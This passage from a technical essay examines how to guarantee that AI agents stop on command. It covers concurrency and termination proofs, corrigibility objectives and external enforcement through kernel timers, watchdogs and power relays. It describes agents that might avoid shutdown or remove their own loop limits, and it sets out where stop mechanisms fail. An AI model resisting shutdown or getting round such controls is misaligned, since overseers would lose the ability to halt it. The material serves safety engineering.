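The refund agent, with its eight workers and list of jobs, is closest to the thread pool. An agent that starts one sub-agent and waits for its answer is more like a procedure making a call, and if sub-agents can do the same, the chain of waiting agents is a call stack. Atig and colleagues also mention a model in which a process can read only the states of the processes it has created. That suits sub-agents that report to a parent, but a stop order has to go from parent to child.

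The case in the table that takes the least computation to analyze, where workers communicate only through locks, fits a stop guarantee badly because workers that check a shared stop flag also communicate through the flag. An analysis could make the program fit this restriction by assuming that each read of the flag could return either value, but it would then also have to consider runs in which a worker never reads the flag as set.

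All these figures are for reachability. Baumann and colleagues (2020) show that, with the same limit on switches per thread, it is also possible to decide whether every run under a fair scheduler ends. The computation required is then non-elementary, meaning it grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

### Which way a method errs

A search that limits context switches is an under-approximation, so any late refund it finds is real, but it does not check runs with more switches. Qadeer and Rehof call the restriction "unsound", the usual term for an analysis that can miss errors.

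Raising the limit until nothing new turns up can still miss states that appear only at a higher limit. *CUBA* (Liu and Wahl, 2018) examines when stopping there is justified. It considers the "visible state", which consists of the shared state and the top symbol of each thread's stack. There are only finitely many visible states, so at some limit the set of reachable ones must stop growing for good. But it can also stop growing temporarily. In one of the paper's two-thread examples, the set was the same for two contexts as for three, then grew again, and reached its final size only at five.

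Liu and Wahl found a test that can often distinguish a pause from the end of the search. The first new visible state after a pause must be of a special kind that particular stack operations produce. If the analysis can rule out all remaining states of this kind, the search is complete, and the program is safe for any number of switches. Most of their test programs settled at a fairly small number of contexts. The method can still run forever on other programs, which Ramalingam's theorem shows is unavoidable for any method that is never wrong.

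A conservative analysis errs in the other direction, usually because it is an over-approximation, which covers every possible run of the program and some impossible ones. It can therefore raise a false alarm about a late run that can never happen.

Schwarz and Erhard (2025), in *Data Race Detection by Digest-Driven Abstract Interpretation*, show how false alarms arise when checking for data races, which occur when two threads access the same data in no fixed order and at least one of them writes. The main thread sets a variable to 0 and then starts a second thread. From then on, both threads take a lock before they write to the variable. An analysis that compares only locks must report a possible race, because the main thread held no lock when it first wrote. The alarm is false because the second thread did not exist yet.

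The remedy is to record more about each thread's past. When Schwarz and Erhard made their analyser, Goblint, track thread identities and the points where one thread waits for another to end, it solved more than five times as many benchmark tasks as it did with locks alone. *Beyond Locks and Thread IDs* (Bund, Erhard and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to barriers, which are points that no thread passes until a set number of threads have arrived. A harness could use a barrier to ensure that all eight workers have stopped before any of them reports having stopped. Bund and colleagues found that current tools lack support for such constructs. Every synchronisation method that an over-approximating tool ignores is a source of false alarms, so the precision of these tools depends on adding support for one construct after another.

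An over-approximation is good evidence that a bad state is unreachable, but poor evidence that a safe state is reachable, because the run that leads there may be one that the approximation added. Even a real run that ends in a safe state shows only that the program can stop. For a stop guarantee, it is therefore more useful to show, with an over-approximation, that no run is still unsafe at the deadline.

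### A conservative analyser on real programs

Large experiments with conservative analysis of stop deadlines are hard to find, but there is a good one for deadlocks. In a deadlock, two or more threads each hold a lock that another needs, so they all wait forever. A stop order that relies on the refund workers' cooperation would fail if they deadlocked. *Sound Static Deadlock Analysis for C/Pthreads* (Kroening, Poetzl and colleagues, 2016) presents an analyser for C programs that use Pthreads, a common thread library.

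At each point where a thread takes a lock, the analyser records which locks the thread may already hold and draws an arrow from each of them to the new one. A cycle of arrows is a possible deadlock, for instance if one worker takes the mail lock while holding the ledger lock and another does the reverse. The analyser dismisses the cycle if it can show that the threads can never be at those points at the same time. This is true if both threads always hold the same third lock there, or if one thread has ended before the other gets that far.

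Kroening and colleagues ran it on 715 programs from the Debian collection of open-source software, with a limit of 30 minutes and 24 gigabytes of memory for each. They assumed that all 715 were free of deadlocks.

| Size in lines of code | Programs | Proved free of deadlock | Alarm | Out of time | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 252 | 130 | 55 | 48 | 19 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 269 | 91 | 35 | 108 | 35 |
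| 10,000–15,000 | 86 | 16 | 9 | 54 | 7 |
| 15,000–20,000 | 93 | 23 | 5 | 64 | 1 |
| 20,000–50,000 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| All | 715 | 262 | 105 | 285 | 63 |

The analyser proved 37% of the programs free of deadlock, raised an alarm for 15%, and gave no answer within the limits for almost half. It proved 52% of programs with up to 5,000 lines free of deadlock, compared with 21% of those above 10,000. Kroening and colleagues also deliberately put deadlocks into eight programs, and the analyser flagged all eight.

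They consider the 105 alarms most likely false, and trace most of them to a single cause. When a program creates its locks as it runs and keeps them in a list, the analyser often cannot tell which lock a given line refers to, so it has to assume it could be any of them. Working out what pointers refer to also took 93% of the running time in a sample of programs. A vendor can avoid the ambiguity about locks by building a harness with a few fixed, named ones.

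A regulator who accepted only proved programs would have rejected 453 of these 715, either because the analysis raised an alarm or because it gave no answer, and probably wouldn't have prevented a single deadlock. Someone also has to read the code after each alarm to decide whether the reported cycle can happen. If most alarms turn out to be false, reviewers may start dismissing them without checking, and then the tool no longer protects against real deadlocks. However, the 262 proofs cover every interleaving, which no number of test runs would do.

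These figures date from 2016, and more computing time would settle more programs. Kroening and colleagues warn that it could also raise the share of false alarms, because the programs that take longest are likely to be larger. The proofs hold only for programs whose behaviour the C standard defines, which excludes, for example, programs with data races. They also cover only deadlocks caused by the order of locks, so a program could be proved free of these and still have a worker that loops forever or waits for a remote server that never answers. Termination proofs deal with loops, and they belong to the view that engineers should build systems that provably stop.

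### A finite check for a deadline

Conservative analysis can prove more about deadlines than these results suggest if the program has a fixed number of threads. The argument here is original and has not been peer reviewed, but it starts from the fact, which Liu and Wahl also rely on, that what a thread can do next depends only on the shared state and the top of its stack.

Each step removes at most one symbol from a stack, so a thread can look at no more than the top T symbols within a deadline of T steps. Suppose also that the shared state and each thread's control location (its current place in the code) determine whether the system is safe. Then two configurations with the same shared state, control locations and top T symbols on every stack will either both meet the deadline or both miss it, if the threads make the same choices in the same order.

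There are only finitely many such combinations, although there are infinitely many stacks. For |G| shared states, n threads, L locations in each thread and s stack symbols, their number is

$$|G| \cdot \bigl(L \cdot (1 + s + s^2 + \dots + s^T)\bigr)^n$$

The sum counts the possible stack tops, from the empty stack up to T symbols.

A toy version of the refund agent has two workers and a deadline of five steps after a stop order. The shared memory records whether the ledger lock is taken and whether a refund is waiting, which makes four shared states. Each worker has three locations and two stack symbols. Each stack then has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 possible tops of up to five symbols, so there are 4 × 9 × 63² = 142,884 cases. If each worker is deterministic, the two workers can take five steps in at most 32 orders. The check therefore requires fewer than 4.6 million short runs, which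 a laptop can finish quickly.

If every case reaches a safe state within five steps, the deadline holds whenever the stop order arrives, because the cases include whatever configuration the agent is in at that moment. The check doesn't depend on how long the agent has been running or how it reached that configuration, so it avoids both Ramalingam's theorem and the difficulty with an agent that obeys stop orders only until some background program halts. That agent fails the check because the cases include a configuration in which the background program has halted, even if the agent would never reach it.

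The check is conservative for the same reason. In one of the 142,884 cases, the ledger lock is marked as taken although neither worker holds it. If both workers need the lock to finish, they wait forever, and the check fails. The real program never reaches this case, because only a worker that takes the lock sets the mark. The vendor can prove that as an invariant and exclude the cases that violate it. Excluding exactly the configurations that never occur would require answering the reachability question, which is undecidable here, but the vendor can exclude many of them without answering it.

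The argument depends on the scheduler. If it can give all five steps to one worker, the other never runs, and almost any program fails. The usual fairness guarantee, that every worker eventually gets a turn, is too weak because that turn can come after the deadline. The scheduler must guarantee each worker a minimum number of turns within T steps. Strict alternation, for example, gives each of the two workers at least two of the five steps, so each must be able to reach safety in two of its own steps. A bound in seconds also requires a time limit on every step, so a call to a remote server counts as a step only if it has a timeout.

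The number of threads also needs a cap. If workers can keep starting new threads, as foo does, the list of cases is no longer finite, and no fixed number of steps is enough to give every thread a turn. A harness that lets sub-agents start sub-agents without limit cannot pass this check.

Even with a cap, the number of cases grows quickly. With eight workers instead of two, it reaches about 6.5 × 10¹⁸, and a real harness has far more than four shared states. An engineer would have to group states together, for instance by treating every reply from the language model as an arbitrary choice among the available tools. This grouping adds further cases that never occur, which cause more false alarms.

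A different stop routine can reduce the number of cases again. Most of the cases come from the stacks, where symbols below the top matter only because a worker might spend its last steps returning from one call after another. If every worker becomes safe without returning from the procedure it is running when the stop order arrives, only the top symbol of each stack can matter. The toy agent then has 324 cases instead of 142,884, and the version with eight workers has about 172 million.

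## The view that systems should be built so that they provably stop

A regulator could admit only AI systems that come with a proof that they stop, and leave it to vendors to write such systems. People who hold this view accept that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops, but the regulator would not need one. They want engineers to start with parts that provably stop, combine them only in ways that preserve the proof, and give up all other programs, including some that would have stopped.

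### Building from parts that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues applied this idea to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) and an extended version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). Both assume that someone has written a judge function, a program that takes an AI system's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A system counts as aligned if the judge would return "true" for all its outputs. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every AI system whether it is aligned. But an engineer can build infinitely many systems with a proven property from a finite stock of models and operations that have it, provided that each operation preserves it.

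A neural network with finitely many layers always halts, because each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the input has L bits, one could in principle run the network on all $2^L$ inputs and have a judge accept or reject each output. That would take far too long, so Melo and colleagues propose running the judge while the system is in use. If the judge rejects an output, the system sends a fixed acceptable answer instead. For example, an agent that handles refunds could replace every refund above a certain amount with a referral to a member of staff. This filter works with any model that always halts, but if a model can run forever, the judge may never receive an output to check.

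Melo and colleagues caution that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned. An agent that empties a shop's bank account and then exits has halted, but it was not aligned.

The claim about decidability also needs a further condition, because a proof that a program always halts does not make it possible to decide in general whether all its answers are good. A slightly changed version of one of Pérez-Acle's programs halts on every request but gives a bad answer to request number n if a given program P halts within n steps. Deciding whether all its answers are good would therefore require deciding whether P ever halts, which no algorithm can do for every P. The question becomes decidable if inputs have a maximum length, as in Melo and colleagues' example of a neural network, or if one time limit T applies to every input, because a program can read only a limited part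 of its input in T steps.

The 2025 version also suggests giving the system a reason to halt, through the utility function

$$U(t,s) = R(s) - C(t)$$

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that rises with the running time t. After some time T, the cost must exceed every possible reward, but this alone doesn't guarantee that the system will stop. Suppose the highest reward is 10, the cost has just reached 10.1, and the system has earned nothing. If one more minute would raise the reward to 10 and the cost to only 10.2, continuing would improve the utility from −10.1 to −0.2. Melo and colleagues also propose a cost that grows exponentially, which solves this problem if rewards are bounded, because an extra minute eventually adds more cost than any reward could offset. But the system must also actually maximise this utility, and their own result shows that no general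 method can check whether a trained system implements the intended objective. They also propose a step counter that forces the system into a final state, which doesn't depend on the system maximising this utility.

### How to prove that a loop ends

In 1949, Turing described the standard method for proving that a program stops. It requires a ranking function, which assigns a value to each state of the program. Urban, in *Termination Analysis*, defines this function by two conditions: the value falls with every step, and the values come from a well-ordered set, such as the whole numbers from 0 upwards, so they cannot keep falling forever.

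Suppose a refund worker cancels its outstanding refunds after a stop order. It has *a* unopened batches and *b* refunds left in the batch it has open. On each pass of its loop, it does one of two things:

- If *b* is above 0, it cancels one refund, so *b* falls by 1.
- If *b* is 0, it opens the next batch, so *a* falls by 1 and *b* becomes 3.

The loop ends when both numbers are 0. Neither number works as a ranking function, because *a* often stays the same and *b* sometimes rises. But this combination does:

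$$f(a,b) = 4a + b$$

Cancelling a refund lowers f by 1. Opening a batch lowers f by 4 and raises it by 3, for a net decrease of 1. A worker with five unopened batches starts at f = 20 and finishes after 20 passes. If each pass takes at most 50 milliseconds, the worker finishes within one second.

Now suppose a remote server decides how many refunds each batch holds. Then no fixed weight for *a* works, because a batch could hold more refunds than the weight allows for. The loop still ends if every batch is finite. The proof compares the pairs (*a*, *b*) in dictionary order, by *a* first and by *b* only when the *a* values are equal. Each pass moves the pair down in this order, and the pair cannot keep falling forever. This shows that the worker eventually stops, but nobody can tell in advance how many passes the loop will take. Proving a deadline requires a ranking in whole numbers with a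 known highest starting value.

Software can search for ranking functions. Because termination is undecidable, *Proving Program Termination*, by Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, allows a prover to return "unknown" but never a wrong answer. An early prover, Terminator, found eight termination bugs in 23 Windows device drivers of 5,000 to 35,000 lines each. Its running times ranged from 5 seconds to 44 hours.

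### Loops that other threads can disturb

The proof about the refund worker fails if a second worker can put failed batches back into the shared queue. Each returned batch raises f by 4, so the first worker might never finish. A prover could examine every interleaving of the two workers' steps, but there are soon too many to check.

*Proving thread termination* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2007) presents a method that examines one thread at a time and replaces all the others with a summary of what they may do to shared data. As Popeea and Rybalchenko (2012) explain, the summary consists of "environment transitions", which stand for the changes that a thread may see between two of its own steps. For the refund agent, the method would work roughly as follows:

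1. The prover looks for a path through the worker's code that might repeat forever.
2. It works out why that path would end if the worker ran alone. Here the reason is that 4a + b falls.
3. It turns the reason into a condition on the other threads, namely that none of them may raise 4a + b.
4. It checks the steps of the other threads against this condition, and adds detail to the summary if the check fails only because the summary is too crude.

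A worker that returns failed batches violates the condition. The vendor can fix this by forbidding workers from returning batches after a stop order. The condition applies to single steps, so the prover can check each thread's code separately.

Cook and colleagues tried their tool on Windows device drivers and found a previously unknown bug. This shows that the method can handle some real systems code, though a driver is much more predictable than an agent that runs whatever commands a language model writes. The method also relies on summaries, which can leave out a fact that the proof needs, such as that the second worker can return each batch only once.

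Later methods can handle more threads. On a test program in which some threads hand out tasks and others process them, Terminator needed 3.4 seconds at the smallest size and 1,397 seconds at the next, and then ran out of memory. A newer prover called Arctor, which tracks only how events depend on one another, handled 100 threads in under three minutes. *Commutativity For Concurrent Program Termination Proofs* saves work in another way: if two threads' steps have the same effect in either order, proving that the program halts under one order covers the other.

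Some threads have no ranking function of their own. For example, a worker that does nothing but repeatedly check a flag ends only if another thread acts. Reinhard, Timany and Jacobs (2020) developed a logic for programs in which some threads wait like this until another thread terminates the whole program. This closely matches a harness in which one thread shuts everything down. Their proofs treat the threads separately but assume a fair scheduler, so they guarantee that the program eventually ends but give no time limit.

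### Where an agent loses its bound

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, using one pass through the network for each. Every pass halts, but the loop that produces the text ends on its own only if the model generates an end marker. Operators therefore cut it off after a set number of tokens. Melo and colleagues point out that some methods for improving a model's reasoning work against stopping. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software suppresses the end marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues. The harness adds an outer loop, in which tool results lead to further requests. This outer loop may never halt, even if everything inside it does.

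Limits on both loops restore the bound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one refund task may use at most 4,000 tokens, each taking up to 20 milliseconds, and five tool calls, each of which the harness cuts off after 10 seconds. The task then ends within

$$4{,}000 \times 0.02\ \text{s} + 5 \times 10\ \text{s} = 130\ \text{s}$$

The proof again uses a ranking function. With k tokens and c tool calls left, the remaining time is at most 0.02k + 10c seconds, and each step lowers this bound by at least the step's duration. The bound ignores the time taken by the harness's own work. It also assumes that cutting off a tool call actually ends it, which did not happen in Joshi's harness.

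The agent as a whole does not have to halt. A shop may want it to process tasks continuously all year, in which case the loop that fetches tasks has no ranking function. The agent will still stop within 130 seconds of a stop order if the loop starts a new task only when nobody has ordered a stop, with the check and the start as one indivisible step.

Sub-agents can break this bound. Suppose a tool call can start a sub-agent with its own budget of 4,000 tokens and five calls, and the parent does not wait for it. Every agent still ends within 130 seconds, but the system may run forever, because each agent can start another before it ends. A limit on depth prevents that. If sub-agents can be nested only three levels deep, the last one ends within 4 × 130 = 520 seconds, provided that every sub-agent starts immediately.

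That proviso is hard to meet, because with five tool calls per agent there can be 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. If the harness runs only eight at a time and each uses its full 130 seconds, they need at least 156 × 130 / 8 = 2,535 seconds, or about 42 minutes. Without the limit of five calls, the queue could grow to any length and no deadline would hold. A harness therefore must cap the number of sub-agents as well as their depth.

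A shared budget gives a better bound. If an agent and all its descendants draw on a single budget of 4,000 tokens and five tool calls, the limit of 130 seconds covers all of them, as long as one of them can always proceed. This is a version of the global execution counter that Melo and colleagues propose. The harness must check and reduce the budget in one indivisible step, or two agents could both use the last call.

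### An agent with no reason to resist

Limits on loops do little if the agent can remove them. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) tries to design an agent that would have no reason to remove them. The word "corrigible" comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. They asked that an agent shut down when told to, neither prevent nor cause its own shutdown, pass these traits on to any agents it creates, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

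Nayebi first shows that an agent that maximises a single stream of reward cannot meet all these demands in every environment. If it expects more reward from running than from being off, for example, it will avoid shutdown. He therefore gives the agent five separate objectives, in strict order of priority:

1. Deference: wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Switch access: do not change the chance that the off-switch works.
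3. Truthfulness: send only true messages.
4. Caution: avoid actions that change what could still be achieved afterwards.
5. Task reward: do the job.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5$ spaced so that no gain on the task can outweigh a breach of the safety objectives. If the task reward lies between −1 and 1 and every breach of caution carries a penalty of one point, the weights 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy his conditions. He proves that in a single round, such an agent's best policy is to always wait for approval, tell the truth and leave the switch alone.

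A real agent would have to learn these objectives and would plan imperfectly. For a single round, Nayebi bounds the probability that it acts without approval, shuts itself down, lies or breaches caution:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{learn}})$$

The constant C depends on the gaps between the weights and is 5/3 in this example. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is about 8%. The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the proof needs a limit on the error in every possible situation. Tests normally measure the average error, which can be small even when the error is large in a rare situation such as an emergency stop.

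The bound for several rounds is much weaker. It uses a discount factor γ, which is the value the agent puts on a reward one round later compared with the same reward now. The proof requires the gain from behaving well in one round to exceed anything the agent could lose in later rounds. Nayebi finds that suitable weights exist if γ is below 1/3, or below a smaller limit if a breach of caution can lose the agent less than a full point. But the weights are strictly ordered, so raising the weight on caution also forces up the three above it. His conditions therefore require γ to be below 1/9, so the agent would barely plan ahead. He suggests clipping rewards when γ is higher, but applying the same clip to every round does not help, because it shrinks the possible gain from good behaviour as much as the later losses.

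A low γ causes a different problem, since the bound for T rounds also contains the factor $1 + 1/\gamma + \dots + 1/\gamma^{T-1}$. With γ = 0.05 and five rounds, this factor is 168,421. Unless the errors are very small, the bound then exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. If there are no errors and the weights meet the conditions, the probability of failure is zero for any number of rounds.

The most important assumption for a stop guarantee is that choosing "off" moves the agent to a shutdown state within one round. The rules of the game define it this way, so the proof does not cover threads that hold locks or tool calls that are still running. It also assumes that the agent maximises the weighted sum and that every sub-agent inherits the same objectives. In the 2026 workshop version, Nayebi describes the work as "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game"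 rather than as the first "implementable" framework, and adds that it is not a turn-key solution for current language models.

### Checking an agent that someone has altered

An attacker might overwrite the five objectives, and Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every altered agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. His proof uses the familiar construction of an agent that misbehaves exactly if some program P halts. He says one could respond by admitting only a restricted class of agents, accepting statistical guarantees, or relying on layers of detection and response. Melo and colleagues would choose the first. Nayebi thinks that people are unlikely to restrict agents in practice, and chooses the other two.

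He then limits the check to a fixed number of steps, H. He calls an agent safe if the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero, and claims that a verifier can decide this in randomised polynomial time. Such a method makes random choices, rarely errs, and takes time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The verifier runs the agent many times, adds random noise to the results to protect private data, and reports "safe" if the estimated rate of violations is below one in four.

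This test does not match the definition, because an agent that violates corrigibility in 10% of runs is unsafe by definition but would normally pass. More runs and a stricter threshold would catch this agent, but no practical number of runs can distinguish a tiny probability from zero. For example, an agent could fill in a large logic puzzle at random and do harm only if it solves the puzzle. This agent is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast and reliable test for safety would also quickly determine whether such puzzles have solutions. Most computer scientists believe no method can do this quickly for every puzzle.

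Repeated runs can show that violations are rare. If 3,000 independent runs of H steps contain no violation, there is about 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 such runs would contain one. That may be useful for an agent that handles small refunds, but the test conditions must match real use. Testing is also an under-approximation, meaning that it covers only some of the system's possible behaviors, so it does not provide the proof that this view calls for.

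### Objections

Some critics argue that systems restricted enough to verify would be less capable. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, calls this the tension between safety and generality. Supporters of provable stopping deliberately accept some loss of generality. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes the stronger claim that any formal system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable ways. Kang and Kim's reply applies here too, since undecidability does not rule out a proof about a particular program.

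Requiring proof only that a system stops seems to sacrifice little capability. A limit on steps rules out only work that exceeds the limit, and the operator can raise it for a harder task. The greater drawback is that engineers must avoid code that the prover cannot handle, even if nothing is wrong with the code. Requiring proof of good behaviour as well would be far more burdensome, since someone would have to write a judge function for everything the agent does.

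Another objection is that a proof covers a model of the system, not its hardware. A ranking function counts steps, and the time each step takes depends on the machine. If a busy server takes 60 milliseconds per token instead of 20, the limit of 130 seconds becomes 290. Engineers have derived time limits for some software, including operating-system kernels, from the code and the processor's design, but a language model that runs on shared remote servers is much harder to analyse. The figure of 20 milliseconds would probably come from measurements, so the proof would be only as reliable as those measurements.

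A system can be certain to finish and still take far too long, which is the most important objection in an emergency. Melo and colleagues suggest that a limit of around $2^{80}$ steps is tractable, in contrast to $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$. At a billion steps per second, $2^{80}$ steps would take about 38 million years. Even the refund task's 130 seconds is 26 times as long as the vendor promised, and all five tool calls might come after the stop order.

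The vendor can shorten the wait by having the harness check for a stop order before every token and every tool call. The proof then has to cover only one step of the loop instead of the whole task, and the stop latency is at most 10 seconds, the longest a single tool call can take. To keep the promise of five seconds, the vendor would have to limit tool calls to five seconds or be able to interrupt them.

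## The view that stopping should be enforced from outside the program

A timer that ends a program after T seconds works regardless of what the program would have done next. Pérez-Acle's program, which runs its own checker and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, can make any advance prediction wrong, but a timer doesn't depend on a prediction. People who want to enforce stopping from outside therefore accept the undecidability results but consider them irrelevant to their approach.

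A proof about the timer also needs to cover only the stopping mechanism, so it holds for every program that runs under the timer. Proving instead that the refund agent's loops end requires covering the agent's code, and that proof may need redoing whenever the vendor changes the code.

### Taking the processor away

A program in an endless loop never hands back the processor by itself. The kernel, which is the core of the operating system and has privileges that ordinary programs lack, therefore sets a hardware timer before it lets a program run. If a refund worker is still running when its time is up, it ends as follows:

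1. The timer sends the processor an interrupt, a signal that makes it suspend the worker and jump to a fixed place in the kernel. Taking the processor from a running program in this way is called preemption.
2. The kernel sees that the worker's time is up and marks its process for termination. (A process is a running program together with its memory and open files.)
3. If the process has threads running on other processor cores, the kernel interrupts those cores as well.
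4. The kernel ends the threads before they can execute any more of their own code, closes the process's files and connections, and reclaims its memory.

This mechanism works whatever the worker is computing. The worker can't switch off the timer because the processor blocks such instructions from ordinary programs. On Linux, a program can ignore a request to terminate but not the kill signal. The one exception that matters for deadlines is a thread waiting inside the kernel, for example for a disk, which may be in a state that the kill signal cannot interrupt. The process then remains until the wait ends. The thread runs none of its own code in the meantime, but the operation it requested may still go through.

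The vendor can ask the workers to stop and then force any that don't. Suppose a stop order reaches the harness within 0.5 seconds, the workers then get 4 seconds to finish what they are doing, and the kernel needs at most 0.2 seconds to end any that remain. The agent then stops within 4.7 seconds. The vendor has to prove only the limits of 0.5 and 0.2 seconds, since a timer sets the 4 seconds. Ending a worker abruptly can do damage, such as leaving a refund half recorded.

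### Watchdogs and power switches

The kernel itself might hang. A watchdog timer guards against this with a separate hardware counter that resets the computer when it reaches zero. Working software restarts the count at regular intervals, so a hang leads to a reset without anyone having to notice it.

A small supervisor program, rather than the AI agent, should restart the watchdog's count, and it should stop doing so once someone orders a stop. If the agent restarted the count, an agent that kept running after a stop order would also keep the watchdog from acting. With a count of one second, the computer resets at most one second after the supervisor receives the order. Computers normally start up again after a reset, so keeping the machine stopped requires something more, such as a switch that holds it in reset until an authorised person releases it.

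Cutting the power requires no working software on the machine. A relay that opens whenever its control signal disappears will also cut the power if the signal cable breaks. The machine may keep running for tens of milliseconds on the charge left in its power supply, or much longer if a backup battery is connected on the machine's side of the relay, so a proof that the machine stops within a given time has to cover the wiring. A power cut also can't recall a payment request that the machine has already sent.

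### Proving a time limit for the kernel

When stopping is enforced from outside the program, the proof has to cover the stop path instead of the program. The stop path is everything that has to work between the stop order and the stop. The guarantee needs an upper limit on the time this path takes. For software, this limit is called the worst-case execution time, the longest a piece of code can take on a given processor, for any input and any starting state of the hardware.

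Measurements alone can't establish a worst-case time limit, because the slowest case may never come up in a test. Blackham, Shi and colleagues mention in *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel* (2011) that others later disproved the limits that the developers of RTLinux, a version of Linux for time-critical work, had derived from measurements. Blackham's team computed a limit for seL4, a kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe machine-checked proofs that the kernel's code meets its specification and correctly enforces access rights, which makes seL4 a natural candidate for a stop path.

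seL4 disables interrupts while its own code runs, and checks for waiting ones at selected points. A timer interrupt could therefore arrive just as the kernel starts a long operation. The worst delay is the longest stretch without such a check, plus the time needed to deliver the interrupt to the program that handles it. Blackham and colleagues computed it in four steps:

1. They extracted every path through the compiled kernel as a graph of blocks, where a block is a run of instructions without branches.
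2. They worked out by hand how often each of the kernel's 56 loops could repeat.
3. A tool called Chronos computed a time limit for each block from a model of the processor. It treated a function separately for every place that calls it, which produced about 400,000 blocks.
4. An optimisation program searched for the slowest path.

The last step maximises

$$\sum_b c_b\,x_b$$

where $c_b$ is the time limit for block b and $x_b$ is the number of times the path runs through it. The path must leave each block as often as it enters it, and no loop may exceed its limit. Solving this for the whole kernel took about four hours.

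The first estimate was more than 20 milliseconds, but it was for a path that could never occur. After Blackham and colleagues excluded several impossible paths by hand, the slowest operation took 1,634.8 microseconds (millionths of a second). Delivering the interrupt added 104.7 microseconds, for a total of 1.74 milliseconds. In a "closed" system, whose designer controls all the code and rules out slow operations such as deleting kernel objects, the limit was 492.1 microseconds, or about 394,000 processor cycles. Both totals are negligible compared with the vendor's five seconds.

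The analysis also showed that a shortcut in seL4 could cause delays with no fixed limit. To save time in the usual case, the kernel left blocked threads in the queue of threads ready to run, and occasionally it had to clear out many of them at once. Blackham's team and the kernel's developers removed the shortcut.

In tests that triggered the worst paths on a real board, the slowest operation took 305.2 microseconds in an open system and 46.4 in a closed one, compared with computed limits of 1,634.8 and 387.4. Part of the difference comes from the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor. The processor replaces cache entries at random, so the analysis could safely count on only a quarter of the cache. *WCET*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives a safe limit about four times the worst measured time for a later analysis on another processor. The group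 believes the true worst case is much closer to the measured time but has no proof, so a guarantee has to use the larger figure.

The limit covers only the time until the handler starts to run, and the handler still has to stop the workers. Removing a process completely is slow, and the worst-case path in the open system deletes a pool of up to 1,024 address spaces. But seL4 always runs the ready thread with the highest priority, so on a single core a top-priority handler can stop all the workers just by continuing to run, and free their memory later.

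These figures apply to one 800-megahertz core with its second-level cache, branch prediction and speculative prefetching switched off. A vendor who wanted the same guarantee would have to accept a slower machine, and an agent that runs on many cores would need a new analysis.

### How a time limit expires

Later work improved both the kernel and the method. Blackham, Shi and Heiser looked for ways to shorten the delay while keeping the kernel simple enough for formal proofs. Slides by NICTA (2012), the Australian research centre where much of this work took place, give the resulting delay as about 200,000 cycles. Sewell, Kam and Heiser (2017), in *High-assurance timing analysis for a high-assurance real-time OS*, automated the search for loop limits, which removed a manual step where a mistake could have made the result wrong.

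The current version of seL4 nevertheless has no valid time limit. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) says that the kernel "lost any hard real-time guarantees". Arm, which designed the processors used in the earlier analyses, stopped publishing the instruction times that the method needs. It later resumed doing so for some cores, but by then the kernel had changed a great deal and nobody was maintaining Chronos. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* adds that the newer kernel is much more complex than the one analysed earlier.

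Sillitoe and colleagues have adapted another tool, which can now analyse the complete kernel for RISC-V, an open processor architecture, in about three hours. So far they have used placeholder values, such as ten repetitions for every loop, so they call the resulting 21 million cycles only an order-of-magnitude estimate. To get real instruction times, they simulate each unit of an open-source processor, record the longest delay, and use a model checker to prove that no delay can be longer. They expect to finish this work in early 2027. A few loops have no fixed limit, so the result will either depend on how the system is configured or require the kernel to check for interrupts more often.

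A processor's manufacturer can thus make it impossible to renew a time limit by withholding a table of numbers.

### Work already queued on a graphics processor

Large language models usually run on graphics processors. There seems to be no published worst-case limit, comparable to the one for seL4, on how long the processors used in data centres take to stop. Calculating one would require the code of the driver and of the software inside the device, as well as time limits for the hardware, and manufacturers keep much of this confidential.

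Ending a process on the main processor does not by itself stop the graphics processor. The process puts pieces of work in a queue, which the graphics processor works through independently. Suppose the queue holds 40 pieces that take 25 milliseconds each. If the driver can discard those that have not started, at most 25 milliseconds of work remain. If it can't, the device may run for another second. A piece that contains an endless loop never finishes, so the driver must also be able to interrupt a running piece or reset the device.

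This may not matter for the refund agent, because its graphics processor only produces text, and late text has no effect once the harness can no longer send refunds. The vendor can leave the processor out of the proof if it has no other connection to the outside world. This option isn't available when the goal is to halt the computation itself, such as a training run, and cutting the power may then be the only method with a known time limit.

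### What a monitor can enforce

A timer cuts off good and bad programs alike. A monitor can be more selective, by watching a program's steps and ending it only when the next step would break a rule. Fred Schneider, who had helped to define liveness in the 1980s, worked out the limits of this method in *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000). A monitor that knows only what the program has done so far can enforce nothing but safety properties, the rules under which some bad thing never happens. His argument rests on what such a monitor can know:

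- It sees a single run, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares runs, such as one that a program's output must reveal nothing about a secret.
- It cannot see the future. If a run already breaks the rule, the monitor has to end it, even if later steps would have put things right.
- It has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, so it cannot enforce a rule that only an endless run would break, such as "every request eventually gets an answer".

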